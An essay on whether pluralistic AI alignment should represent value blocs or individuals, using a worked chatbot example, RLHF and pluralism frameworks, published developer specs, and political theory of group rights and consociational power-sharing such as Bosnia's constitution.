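# Should a pluralistic AI represent groups with shared values or individuals?

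## The question and the background it needs

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that reflect or serve people with different values, instead of one average set of values. Developers must decide whether such a system should represent groups, such as a religion, a nation or a political camp, each with a view it tries to respect, or individuals, whatever groups they belong to. Political theorists have argued over the same choice for decades, in disputes about special rights for minorities and about consociation, a form of democracy in which the main communities of a divided country share government. The choice is newer in AI, and developers often make it without saying so when they decide whose opinions to collect and how to combine them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes little sense to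 ask whether a system is aligned without specifying for whom. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still serve some people at the expense of others.

A man might ask a chatbot whether he should go to his sister's wedding to a woman when his religion forbids such marriages. A devout member of his congregation may want the chatbot to answer that the rule binds him and he should stay away. A secular liberal would probably want it to tell him that the choice is his own. Others would prefer an answer that takes the rule seriously but still looks for a way to support his sister, perhaps by missing the ceremony and coming to the dinner. None of these answers is neutral. A believer who holds that religious law is not a matter of personal choice would see even "decide for yourself" as a mistaken position.

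Suppose that 100 people use this chatbot and each prefers one answer to the wedding question: R (follow the religious rule), S (decide for yourself) or M (the mixed answer). Ninety of them belong to one of two value blocs. A value bloc is a group that designers treat as a unit because they believe its members share values, and that has standing as a group in how they train an AI or how it answers.

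| | Prefer S | Prefer R | Prefer M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 45 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| Bloc B | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| No bloc | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 35 | 10 | 100 |

The blocs lean in opposite directions, but a quarter of bloc A prefers R and a third of bloc B prefers S. Of the 35 people who want the religious answer, 15 are in the bloc that mostly does not. Such splits are plausible because a group label is often a weak guide to what a particular member thinks.

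### Preference training and the majority

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using human judgments. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators see a request with two answers and pick the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

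The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that the probability of an annotator choosing answer S over answer R is 1/(1 + e^−(r_S − r_R)), where r_S and r_R are the answers' scores, so the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. The formula has no term for the annotator. If devout people choose R and secular people choose S, the reward model can't represent that difference between the groups, only how often S is chosen overall.

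Suppose the 100 people are the annotators, and the ten who prefer M skip the comparison between S and R. Then 55 choose S and 35 choose R, and the fitted gap is ln(55/35), or about 0.45. This small gap fairly reflects a divided population. The minority loses out when the developers train the chatbot to maximize the score. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give S every time, because S scores slightly higher. With a penalty of strength β, and a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the best policy gives S and R in the odds (55/35)^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1, these match the odds in the population, 55 to 35. At β = 0.1, they are about 92 to 1, and the 35 people who prefer R would see their answer roughly once in 93 requests.

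Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Position*, arguing that RLHF fits the "average" preference and so treats human variation as noise when it is information. Another difficulty is that the majority is a majority of annotators. If the developers had hired only from bloc B, R would have won by two to one. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide alignment, and that the people with power over annotators, such as project managers and the clients who order the data, often choose which values get priority.

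### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues defined three alternatives to targeting a single average, and the field now uses their terms for them: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The chatbot behaves quite differently under each, but all three definitions leave open whether it should represent groups or individuals.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time.) Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The man who asks about the wedding would get R, S and M together, with the case for each. They suggest that developers could find the range by surveying a population, clustering the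 replies and keeping those above some minimum level of support. A minimum of 5% would admit all three answers, while a minimum of 15% would exclude M, the mixed answer. A designer could instead admit any view held by a majority of some bloc. R and S would then get in, but M would stay out however many unaffiliated people held it, because it isn't the majority view in any bloc. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the window is hard to define, and that a badly drawn one produces false balance.

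Steerable pluralism means that the model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective. Formally, the developers fix a set of attributes, and the model must answer a request in a way that is consistent with a given attribute from that set. The attribute may be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. The man might ask for an answer "as bloc B sees it", but it is not obvious what a faithful answer would be when 20 members of bloc B say one thing and 10 say another. He might instead ask for an answer from someone who puts religious law first, a description that fits people in both blocs. Or he could describe his own convictions in so much detail that the attribute fits only him. Steering can therefore represent either groups or individuals, and whoever draws up the list of attributes decides how specific the user can be. The paper warns that broadly defined attributes risk stereotyping,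 or "flattening", the people they stand for.

In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. For the 100 people, this means S in 55% of replies, R in 35% and M in 10%. This is the right approach for some purposes, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest simulating a population or testing a survey before giving it to real respondents. It works badly for giving advice. Each user's chance of receiving the answer they prefer equals the share of the population that agrees with them, so on average 43.5 people in 100 would get their own answer (55 × 0.55 + 35 × 0.35 + 10 × 0.10). Always answering S would satisfy 55. The target also depends on which population the designer chooses as the reference. S has 55% of the whole population, 75% of bloc A and 33% of bloc B. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population is for a general system like ChatGPT,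 but leave the question open.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to mid-October 2026, therefore separate the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose preferences define success. Those preferences can be a whole population's, a country's or region's, or a subgroup's. To show why the level matters, they give an example in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two percentages still reports the correct 50% for the population, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Wu and Bodhwani do not extend this argument to individuals, but it can apply to them too. A model might report bloc A's 75% correctly and still be wrong about as many as half of the people in it.

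Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the literature suggests that researchers have mostly settled on groups. They found 29 papers that state both a kind of pluralism and a set of real people to measure it against. Some papers cover several combinations of the two, which makes 38 combinations. Of these, 31 use a country, a region or a subgroup, and the other seven use an undivided population. Wu and Bodhwani leave out individuals because they treat personalisation as a neighbouring field. They argue that predicting what one user prefers does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population, which seems right as a point about measurement. But it means they would not include a chatbot if the only evidence were that it gave each user exactly the answer they wanted.

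### Three positions

There are three main answers to the question of which unit an AI should represent. The first is that a designer can fix the value blocs in advance and give each bloc a fair share of representation, whatever the topic. On the wedding question, members of bloc A would then get S and members of bloc B would get R. Of these members, 65 would get the view they hold and 25 would get their bloc's majority view instead. The ten people without a bloc would not be represented.

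A designer can instead represent individuals by building a profile of each person's values from what that person says and chooses. In principle, all 100 people could then receive the answer they prefer. But the chatbot would need a great deal of information about each person, and profiles alone do not determine what to do when one answer has to serve everybody, such as a rule on what the chatbot must refuse to do.

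The remaining option is to group people separately for each question. The 15 people in bloc A and the 20 in bloc B who prefer R would count as a group of 35 on questions about weddings and religious law, but the same people may disagree about taxes. This approach lets minorities keep some of the influence that comes from numbers, without giving anyone a permanent label. Someone must still decide how to find such groups and how large they must be to count.

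The case for representing individuals looks strong if an AI can give different users different answers, because giving one person R doesn't stop another from getting S. If it must give all 100 people the same answer, they are like citizens under one law, and the old arguments about majorities and minorities fully apply.

### What the laboratories have published

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which instructions come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model, and from users, with the higher authority prevailing in a conflict. The chain does not include society. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it does not want its models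 to pursue that goal by themselves, because that would mean ruling on morality at a very broad level. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone. Most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change, including the model's point of view.

OpenAI kept this structure when it revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when someone asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not infer that a user wants a particular perspective merely from what it thinks the user would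 like to hear. So the man with the wedding invitation can have the religious answer if he asks for one from within his tradition, but he should get the objective default if the chatbot is only guessing that he is devout. These cases can be hard to separate, since the same revision lets past conversations and memories inform the model's understanding of what a person intends and prefers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model substituting its own judgment for a user's or for society's choice about its future. OpenAI treats both as ways of undermining human agency.

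*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives society a larger place, saying that Anthropic wants its model Claude to help society as well as the people it serves directly. Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, who include operators (businesses and others that build on the model) and users. It should weigh the interests of third parties but not take orders from them. Claude should also respect a user's right to decide matters within the user's own life, which would seem to include whose wedding to attend. The document describes good values as care and practical judgment, not "a fixed set of 'correct' values".

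Religious and cultural groups advise Anthropic, but no tradition receives a share of Claude's answers or a veto over them. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's dialogues with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the talks will inform Claude's constitution and training, but it rules out aligning its models with any one tradition's worldview and wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth.

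On paper, both companies are closest to the individualist position, in that neither lists a religion, a nation or a party among those whose instructions count. But a group can still give instructions as a developer or an operator. For example, a church that builds its own app on one of these models can have it answer from the church's point of view for whoever chooses to use it.

Two matters are still open. The first concerns people who never use the chatbot but are affected by it. Ziems and colleagues call them indirect stakeholders and give the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take notes. The sister in the wedding case is another. The second concerns the default, which the company writes and trains. Most people give no instruction about perspective, so they all get the same default. OpenAI wants it to be objective and Anthropic wants it to draw on many viewpoints,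 but somebody still has to decide how much room an objective answer gives to R, S and M, and whether to base that on 100 people or two blocs.

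## Arguments for and against giving rights to groups

A designer who bases the default on two blocs instead of 100 people gives each bloc a standing that its members do not have individually. Political philosophers have long argued about when a group should have such standing, and one difficulty is saying who would hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group, not one that its members hold individually. The usual example is a people's right to govern itself. No member can exercise it alone, and it is more than the sum of the members' rights to run their own lives, because it also covers what happens to the rest of the group. By contrast, if only the members of an indigenous minority have a right to fish in certain waters, each member holds that right and uses it by going fishing. Both are group-differentiated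 rights, a term the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka coined for rights that a society gives to one group and not to everyone.

Not every group can hold a right as a body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter French thinks a group needs rules, offices and a way of making decisions. A business corporation meets this test, but people at a bus stop and middle-income earners do not. A church with a governing council could also meet it, but a value bloc that a designer found by clustering survey answers could not, since none of its members can decide for the rest. Other philosophers require less, and some treat a group right as one that the members hold jointly, not one that belongs to the group as a separate entity. Even if a bloc fails every such test, its members can each hold a right because they belong to it, such as a right to have the chatbot answer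 from within their religion.

### Kymlicka's argument from individual freedom

Kymlicka defends group-differentiated rights without supposing that groups matter more than people. *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (Kukathas, 1997), a critical review of Kymlicka's 1995 book *Multicultural Citizenship*, sets out his reasoning. Kymlicka starts from the liberal idea that people should be free to choose how to live and to change their minds later. To choose, they need options and some sense of which are worth having. Kymlicka holds that people get both from a "societal culture", a culture whose schools, media, economy and government offer ways of life across the whole range of human activity. Such cultures usually have their own territory and language.

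Kymlicka argues that people need their own societal culture for this purpose, because most have strong bonds to it. He accepts that they can move to another, but thinks this is so hard that nobody can fairly demand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites another reason from his work, that people's self-respect depends partly on whether others respect their group.

The rest of the argument is about equality. Members of the majority have a secure culture without asking for it, because they win the votes and make up most of the market. A minority can lose its land or its schools when others outbid or outvote it, and its members did not choose to be born into the smaller culture. Liberal egalitarians such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin believe that a just society corrects inequalities that people did not choose. Kymlicka concludes that if they are right, society owes the minority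 some protection, and owes it to the members as individuals. A government also cannot avoid the issue by leaving culture alone. It can do without an official church, but its courts must use some language, its provinces must have boundaries, and it must choose which days its offices close.

For Kymlicka, a group's rights depend on how it became part of the state. He would give self-government to national minorities such as the Québécois or the Maori, who had their own territory and institutions before a larger state absorbed them. Immigrants would get help with integrating and some legal exemptions, such as letting Sikhs ride motorcycles without helmets, but no self-government, because most of them chose to come. Either kind of group might temporarily get guaranteed political representation to offset systematic disadvantage. Knight, in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, objects that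 the immigrants' children did not choose to come. They have weaker rights than the children of a national minority because of what their parents or grandparents did, which looks like the kind of unchosen inequality that Kymlicka wanted to correct. It is hard to see how he could answer this objection from his own premises.

Kymlicka also limits what a group may do with its rights. External protections guard a group against outsiders' decisions, such as a vote to close its schools. Internal restrictions limit the freedom of the group's own members, for example by denying education to girls or punishing people who question a doctrine. Kymlicka argues that liberals should accept external protections that make groups more equal and reject internal restrictions, because a culture is valuable as a setting in which people choose. By this standard, a religious bloc could ask that a chatbot present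 its teaching accurately, but not that the man invited to his sister's wedding hear only that teaching.

Some measures both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. Knight discusses Canadian policies that forbid aboriginal people to sell land in their homelands to outsiders. The policies protect the community from richer buyers, but members who want to move away have to give up their homes for less than market value. Kukathas objects that, under Kymlicka's theory, an internal restriction can be wrong without anyone having the authority to remove it. This is because Kymlicka thinks a liberal majority should not force its principles on a self-governing minority except in extreme cases such as slavery or genocide.

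### Three policies that individual rights do not prevent

Someone could agree that culture matters this much and still think ordinary civil rights are enough to protect it. Freedom of religion, for example, is an individual right, and it has allowed many faiths to flourish. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) accepts that such rights are enough for many groups, but describes three ways a state can leave a national minority powerless without violating any member's civil or political rights.

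A government can encourage outsiders to settle in a minority's homeland until they outnumber the minority. John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, wanted the Métis, a people of mixed indigenous and European descent, kept down with a strong hand until they were "swamped by the influx of settlers". Individual rights do not prevent such a policy and may even help it. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic republics defended their settlement there by citing their right to move freely within the Soviet Union. To protect themselves, minorities ask for land that only they can use, or for a rule that newcomers must live in the area for a long time before voting in local elections.

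Internal boundaries can have a similar effect. After the Revolution, the French state divided the country into 83 departments, deliberately splitting up the historical regions of the Basques, the Bretons and other linguistic minorities. In nineteenth-century Florida, the authorities instead merged the Hispanics' territory into a larger unit where they were outnumbered. Under either arrangement, all members of a minority can have the right to vote and stand for office and still have no influence. Kymlicka therefore thinks that national minorities need self-government, group-based representation and vetoes over matters that directly affect their cultural survival.

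The remaining case is language. States usually run their schools, courts and civil service in the majority's language, and according to Kymlicka, there is strong evidence that languages do not survive for long unless people use them in public life. After 1848, English-language schools in the American Southwest replaced the Spanish ones that treaties had guaranteed. Families could still speak Spanish at home, but this did not restore their schools. Kymlicka suggests that a minority may need its language to be the only official one in its territory, because otherwise newcomers can study and work in the majority's language and never learn the local one.

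Critics often call these demands collectivist. Kymlicka answers that majorities make the same demands and get what they want. Western countries restrict immigration partly to protect their societies and cultures. English-speaking North Americans would surely refuse to join a single Spanish-speaking state covering all of the Americas, even if the United Nations voted for it democratically.

The three cases are a strong argument for giving rights to peoples who have a homeland. In each case, the harm comes from a decision about who may settle in a place, where a boundary runs or which language a school uses, and that decision has to be the same for everyone there. People who share only beliefs and live scattered among everyone else have no territory to lose and usually no language of their own, but they can still lose every vote. Kymlicka mentions the Catholics of Northern Ireland, who were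 an ineffective opposition between 1920 and 1972 under an electoral system that kept the Protestant majority united.

### Representation without shared values

The political theorist Iris Marion Young based the case for group representation on oppression instead of culture. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young held that supposedly impartial procedures tend to treat the dominant group's experience as normal. Young therefore proposed giving oppressed groups public resources to organise, a guarantee that officials would consider their policy proposals, and a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as reproductive policy for women. Young excluded groups united only by a political belief, and saw no need for special representation of privileged groups, which are already heard. Kymlicka complained that Young's list of oppressed groups would cover about 80% of Americans,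 and the argument indeed sets no obvious limit on how many groups qualify.

In later work, Young wrote that the members of a group share a perspective, by which she meant the experiences and questions from which their thinking starts. She did not expect them to reach the same conclusions. A designer could follow Young by putting some members of bloc B on the panel that writes the chatbot's rules, even though they disagree with each other about the wedding.

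Kymlicka's theory needs a way to tell cultures apart, and *Rethinking Culture* (Patten, 2011) explains why that is difficult. If a culture is a set of beliefs and values that all its members hold and nobody else does, then hardly any group has one, because members disagree among themselves and some outsiders agree with them. A state that protected the values attributed to a group would also risk oppressing the members who reject them. But if a culture is something vaguer, it is not clear how anyone could count cultures, or tell a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared. Critics conclude that cultural rights depend either on a false view of groups, which they call essentialism, or on no definite view at all.

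Patten avoids this problem by defining a culture by upbringing. People share a culture when they were shaped by the same institutions and practices, such as schools, media, workplaces and a language, and other people were shaped by different ones. The culture continues as long as its existing members control the upbringing of new ones. Quebec's values changed dramatically in the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, but French-speaking Quebecers still raised and taught the next generation, so by this definition their culture survived. Patten contrasts this with Misael, a Machiguenga man in the Peruvian Amazon who moves his family to a river port so that his children can go to a better school. Their teachers will be non-Machiguenga and teach in Spanish, and their bosses will probably be non-Machiguenga too. If enough families do the same, the culture will disappear, even though each family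 chose to move.

People who grow up under the same influences can still turn out very differently, as siblings do. Some embrace the older generation's beliefs and others rebel. This makes Patten's argument hard to use in support of an AI that represents value blocs, because he can defend cultural rights only by giving up the claim that members of a culture share values. A right to schools in one's own language can still be justified without that claim, since it is as useful to the rebel as to the traditionalist. But a rule that gives everyone in bloc A the answer S can't be, because 15 of the bloc's 60 members prefer R.

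Patten (2015), in *Equal Recognition*, also justifies the rights in a different way. He argues that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the commitments they actually hold, so the state should accommodate those commitments equally. He calls this neutrality of treatment, and it depends on what a policy gives people, not on why lawmakers adopted it or how things turn out. A government that borrows the symbols of the majority religion just to strengthen its own legitimacy is not neutral, even if it has no interest in spreading the faith. If a way of life dies out because people find it boring, the state has not treated it unfairly as long as it accommodated it as well as the others. Favouring whichever culture is struggling would not be neutral. In *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, Patten compares this to a football referee who helps whichever team is losing to make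 the match more exciting.

### Objections and replies

Kukathas (1998), in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, would prefer the state not to recognise groups at all. He calls them "mutable social formations" and adds that some have their present size and character because a government recognised them. When California put Portuguese Americans on its list of official minorities, people with any Portuguese ancestry gained a reason to identify with the group. Kymlicka's categories of national minorities and immigrants also fit some peoples badly. The Ngarrindjeri of South Australia count as a national minority and the Chinese of Malaysia as immigrants, but Kukathas points out that the Chinese have their own schools, media and businesses, while the Ngarrindjeri have shared memories but no institutions that embody their culture. He concludes that the state should keep the peace and let people form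 and leave groups freely, without caring which cultures thrive.

The obvious reply, which Kukathas expects from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, is that an indifferent state lets the majority's standards prevail. Kukathas largely concedes this, saying that majorities do tend to absorb minorities and that no culture has a right to survive. But he denies that this makes the state partisan. Every state has some language and some holidays, he argues, just as a building's frame has some colour, and it does not follow that the state is promoting them. This seems to dismiss the problem too easily. Parents who cannot find a school in their own language gain little from knowing that the government has no cultural aims, and their disadvantage at least counts under Patten's test. Kukathas's point about changing groups is harder to answer, because if a right depends on membership, somebody has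 to decide who the members are and keep deciding as the group changes.

The British political theorist Brian Barry objected that equality means common rules. Jacob Levy's chapter *Classifying Cultural Rights* summarizes Barry's argument against exemptions. If a law restricts liberty without good reason, the legislature should repeal it for everybody, and if the law is justified, everybody should obey it. For example, if a helmet law is justified because it saves lives, Sikhs should not be exempt, because it would save their lives too.

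Levy answers that the same rule can be a minor inconvenience for one person and a violation of something sacred for another. If the state's reason for the rule is good but not overriding, it may do best to keep the rule and exempt the people it hurts most, as the United States did when it banned alcohol but let Catholics and Jews use wine in their ceremonies. Levy would not extend this to laws against rape or child abuse, because the interests they protect are far too important. He also admits a drawback, that officials must determine who belongs to a group and perhaps whether a person's faith is sincere. Levy's answer succeeds against Barry's either-or argument, but it supports only rights that individuals exercise, not a vote or veto for a church.

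Barry also thought that justice entitled minorities only to equal civil rights and fair opportunities. Patten replies that a state could guarantee both and still arrange its institutions in several ways, some of which accommodate minorities much better than others. He argues that, other things being equal, the state should choose one of the more accommodating arrangements.

Jeremy Waldron disputes the premise that people need one secure culture of their own. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he takes his picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie and warns that real-world communities "do not come ready-packaged". In *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* (2004), he adds that people today know how other societies live and have learned to criticise their own. Kymlicka replies, in a passage Patten quotes, that ideas from elsewhere mean something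 to people only once they enter a shared vocabulary, in practices based on a shared language. Patten is unconvinced, because people with very little in common can still hold a conversation.

Patten keeps a narrower version of Kymlicka's argument, that people need general skills, above all a language, that give them access to enough jobs, religions, entertainment and political life. French gives people enough access in Quebec, but Italian does not in the United States. Even Waldron's cosmopolitan, who can borrow from any number of cultures, needs such a language.

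Amartya Sen and Kwame Anthony Appiah object that recognition treats one of a person's identities as the one that counts. In *Identity and Violence* (2006), Sen points out that a person has a nationality, a profession, a language, political opinions and perhaps a religion, and argues that people should decide for themselves how much each of these matters in a given situation. A government that deals with its citizens through religious leaders takes part of that decision away from the citizens. Appiah worries that official recognition encourages a script for how a member of the group ought to live. He also doubts that identities correspond to cultures. Patten reports that Appiah thinks Americans are more likely than ever to identify with groups, even though many of those groups barely exist as separate cultures.

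Patten agrees that a person's identity and culture can differ, and his definition lets one person belong to several cultures, for example by being Western, American and Californian. Some rights also impose very little on the people who hold them. A Muslim employee who is entitled to a day off for a festival can go to work instead. Representation is harder to defend in this way, because someone who represents Muslims on a council speaks for all of them, including those who would rather have a representative for tenants or doctors.

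### Which premises carry over to an AI

A town can have only one boundary and a few kinds of school, but a chatbot can give one user a religious answer and the next a secular one with little extra work. The 55 people who prefer S therefore do not outvote the 35 who prefer R unless the developer makes them share an answer. Kymlicka's point that it is hard to leave one's culture matters less here, since a system that adapts to its users does not require them to leave. Other people also cannot join a user's conversation and outnumber him there. Sen and Appiah's objection becomes stronger. Institutions often deal with people by category because they cannot get to know each of them, and this reason applies less to a chatbot.

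The premise that choice depends on a culture and its language holds up better. A model can describe more ways of life than any school could, which fits Waldron's view, but it learns from text, and most of the world's languages have little of it. A Machiguenga speaker may have to ask in Spanish to get the help that a Spanish speaker gets. By Patten's definition of a culture, a chatbot tutor built by outsiders is also one more part of a child's upbringing that the community does not control. Personal settings cannot make up for the missing text, because a model will not learn a language from one user's preferences. Somebody has to collect speech and writing and pay speakers to judge the model's answers, and then every speaker benefits. But the group here is a language community, and helping it does not require assuming that its members share the same values.

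Choosing a default brings back the problem of unchosen disadvantage. Suppose the chatbot gives S to anyone who does not mention religion. A devout user then has to explain himself before he gets the answer he wants, while a secular user does not, which would be unequal accommodation by Patten's standard. The default also depends on whose opinions the developer pools. Bloc B prefers R by 20 to 10, but once the developer combines its members with everyone else, S wins by 55 to 35, much as the Hispanics of Florida became a minority in a larger unit. The developer could give each bloc a fixed share in setting the default. A simpler remedy is for the chatbot to ask the man what kind of advice he wants, which would help all 35 people who prefer R, including the 15 in bloc A.

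Asking does not help with decisions that bind everyone, such as what the chatbot must refuse to do or which annotators the developer hires. Young's argument still mostly applies to these decisions. A panel of secular people might write a rule against demeaning same-sex couples and not notice that it also stops the chatbot from explaining what the man's religion teaches. Believers on the panel probably would notice. Barry's challenge is also useful here, because a rule that needs an exemption for believers may be too broad. A student of religion would want the explanation too. But a seat on the panel only lets bloc B state its views. If the panel decides by majority vote, bloc B can lose every time, unless the members have agreed on some other way to share power.

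## How divided societies share power among groups

A bloc that expects to lose every majority vote can ask for different rules. The political scientist Arend Lijphart worked out the best-known set after studying his native Netherlands. For about fifty years from 1917, Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists mostly kept to their own schools, newspapers, unions and broadcasters. The country was calm, though many political scientists expected such a divided country to be unstable. Lijphart argued that this was because the communities' leaders had agreed to govern together. He called this system consociational democracy, and in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) he described its four devices: a grand coalition, a mutual veto, proportionality and autonomy for each community.

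### Lijphart's four devices

In a grand coalition, leaders of all the main communities sit in the government, so that no minority spends decades in opposition. Switzerland has divided its seven cabinet seats among its largest parties on this principle since 1959. But voters who dislike the government have no opposition to replace it with. A grand coalition is also fragile where the partners distrust each other, because any one of them can bring it down by leaving.

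A community with ministers can still lose every vote in cabinet, so Lijphart's mutual veto lets it block decisions that threaten its vital interests. This risks deadlock, but Lijphart thought the risk manageable because a group that blocks everything will have its own proposals blocked too, and a group that knows it has a veto may feel secure enough not to use it. In Cyprus, however, vetoes did cause deadlock. Under the 1960 constitution, tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members withheld their votes to put pressure on the government in other disputes, which left the new state without an income tax law. The partnership between the two communities ended in fighting in December 1963.

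Proportionality means that communities get parliamentary seats, civil service jobs and public money roughly in line with their numbers. It stops the largest group from taking everything, and it settles many disputes by formula instead of negotiation. But the formula can go out of date. From 1943, Lebanon's Christians had six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio based on a 1932 census. Muslims later came to outnumber Christians, but no government dared to hold another census. The ratio lasted until 1989, when an agreement to end the civil war replaced it with equal shares.

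Autonomy lets each community run its own affairs, especially schools and, in some countries, family law. Outsiders then cannot outvote it on matters that concern only its members, and the groups have less to quarrel about in the shared government. This works best where communities live apart or already have their own institutions. Where they are mixed, somebody has to decide which authority governs each person. A member who disagrees with the community's leaders may also be worse off than under laws that apply to everyone.

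### Corporate and liberal consociation

A country that adopts all four devices still has to decide which groups they are for. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary distinguish two ways to decide. In a corporate consociation, the law names the groups in advance, while in a liberal one, any group that wins enough votes gets a share of power.

Suppose a panel of ten people writes the rules on what the chatbot in the wedding example must refuse to do. A corporate designer would reserve the seats for the two blocs, perhaps seven for bloc A and three for bloc B, leaving none for the ten people who belong to neither. A liberal designer would hold an election in which anyone could put forward a list of candidates. If people voted according to their view of the wedding, the list for S (decide for yourself) would get 55 votes, R (follow the religious rule) 35 and M (the mixed answer)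 10. The D'Hondt method, a common way of turning votes into seats, divides each list's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and awards the seats to the ten largest results. S would win six seats, R three and M one.

The 15 supporters of R in bloc A and the 20 in bloc B would have pooled their votes without anyone asking which bloc they belonged to. But people can also vote as members of a bloc if they prefer, and the same method would then give six seats to bloc A, three to bloc B and one to the unaffiliated.

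McGarry and O'Leary prefer the liberal form of power sharing because a corporate system depends on identities being fixed and members of each group wanting much the same thing. A liberal system rewards whatever identities voters care about at the time, whether ethnic, religious or class-based. If a community splits, both halves can win seats, and if people stop caring about an old division, the parties based on it shrink.

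The corporate form guarantees groups a share of power. A community that has just fought a war may refuse to sign a peace agreement that makes its safety depend on turnout at the next election. In *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the political scientist Grbavac cites a comparison by Andreas Juon, who found that very small minorities tend to have a larger share of power in liberal consociations than in corporate ones. But the same research suggests that the liberal form can widen the gap between the majority and all the minorities together, because a large minority loses the equal standing that a corporate system would give it.

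### Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia and Herzegovina is the standard example of the corporate form. Its constitution is an annex to the Dayton Agreement, the treaty that ended the war of 1992–95, in which about 100,000 people died. Under the constitution, Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims), Croats and Serbs are the three "constituent peoples", and all other citizens are "Others". The country consists mainly of two largely self-governing Entities. Most Bosniacs and Croats live in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and most Serbs live in the Republika Srpska.

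In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights described how Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs share power. The three-member Presidency consists of a Bosniac and a Croat from the Federation and a Serb from the Republika Srpska. Both chambers of parliament must approve every law. The House of Representatives has 42 members of any ethnicity, 28 from the Federation and 14 from the Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniacs, five Croats and five Serbs. Citizens classed as Others, who identify with none of these three peoples, cannot sit in it.

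In Bosnia and Herzegovina's House of Peoples, the Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs have five delegates each. If three of a people's delegates declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people, the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates, so the same three can vote it down. If another people's delegates object that no vital interest is at stake, a commission of three has five days to settle the dispute. If it fails, the dispute goes to the Constitutional Court. Each of the country's two Entities also has a veto. In the House of Representatives, ten of the 14 members from the Republika Srpska can block a measure that the other 32 members support.

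All this depends on people's ethnicity, yet the constitution has no test for it. People belong to whichever group they claim, and the group need not accept them. The Others are everyone who does not claim to be a Bosniac, a Croat or a Serb, and in the 2013 census they were 3.7% of the population. Grbavac's breakdown shows how little they have in common. They include 37,110 people who call themselves Bosnians, 27,055 who refused to answer, 12,583 Roma and 76 who gave their identity as Jedi.

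Both Entities reserve seats for the Others in their own upper chambers, but Grbavac argues that the Others cannot really fill them. Members of the lower assemblies who declare themselves Others choose these representatives. To enter such an assembly, a party needs 3% of the vote, and the Others are 2.1% of the population in the Republika Srpska and less than 3% in six of the Federation's ten cantons. Politicians from the large parties therefore declare themselves Others to take the seats. Some also switch between Bosniac, Croat and Serb to fit a vacancy.

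Grbavac suggests letting only registered members of a minority vote for its representatives, and adopting a rule from South Tyrol, in northern Italy, where people can change their declared group only once every ten years. This would make fraud harder, but it could also keep people registered in a group for up to ten years after they stopped identifying with it.

### The Strasbourg rulings

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, were both prominent in public life. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they could not stand for the Presidency or the House of Peoples. Their government replied that the rules had ended one of the most destructive conflicts in recent European history, and that the country was not ready for simple majority rule.

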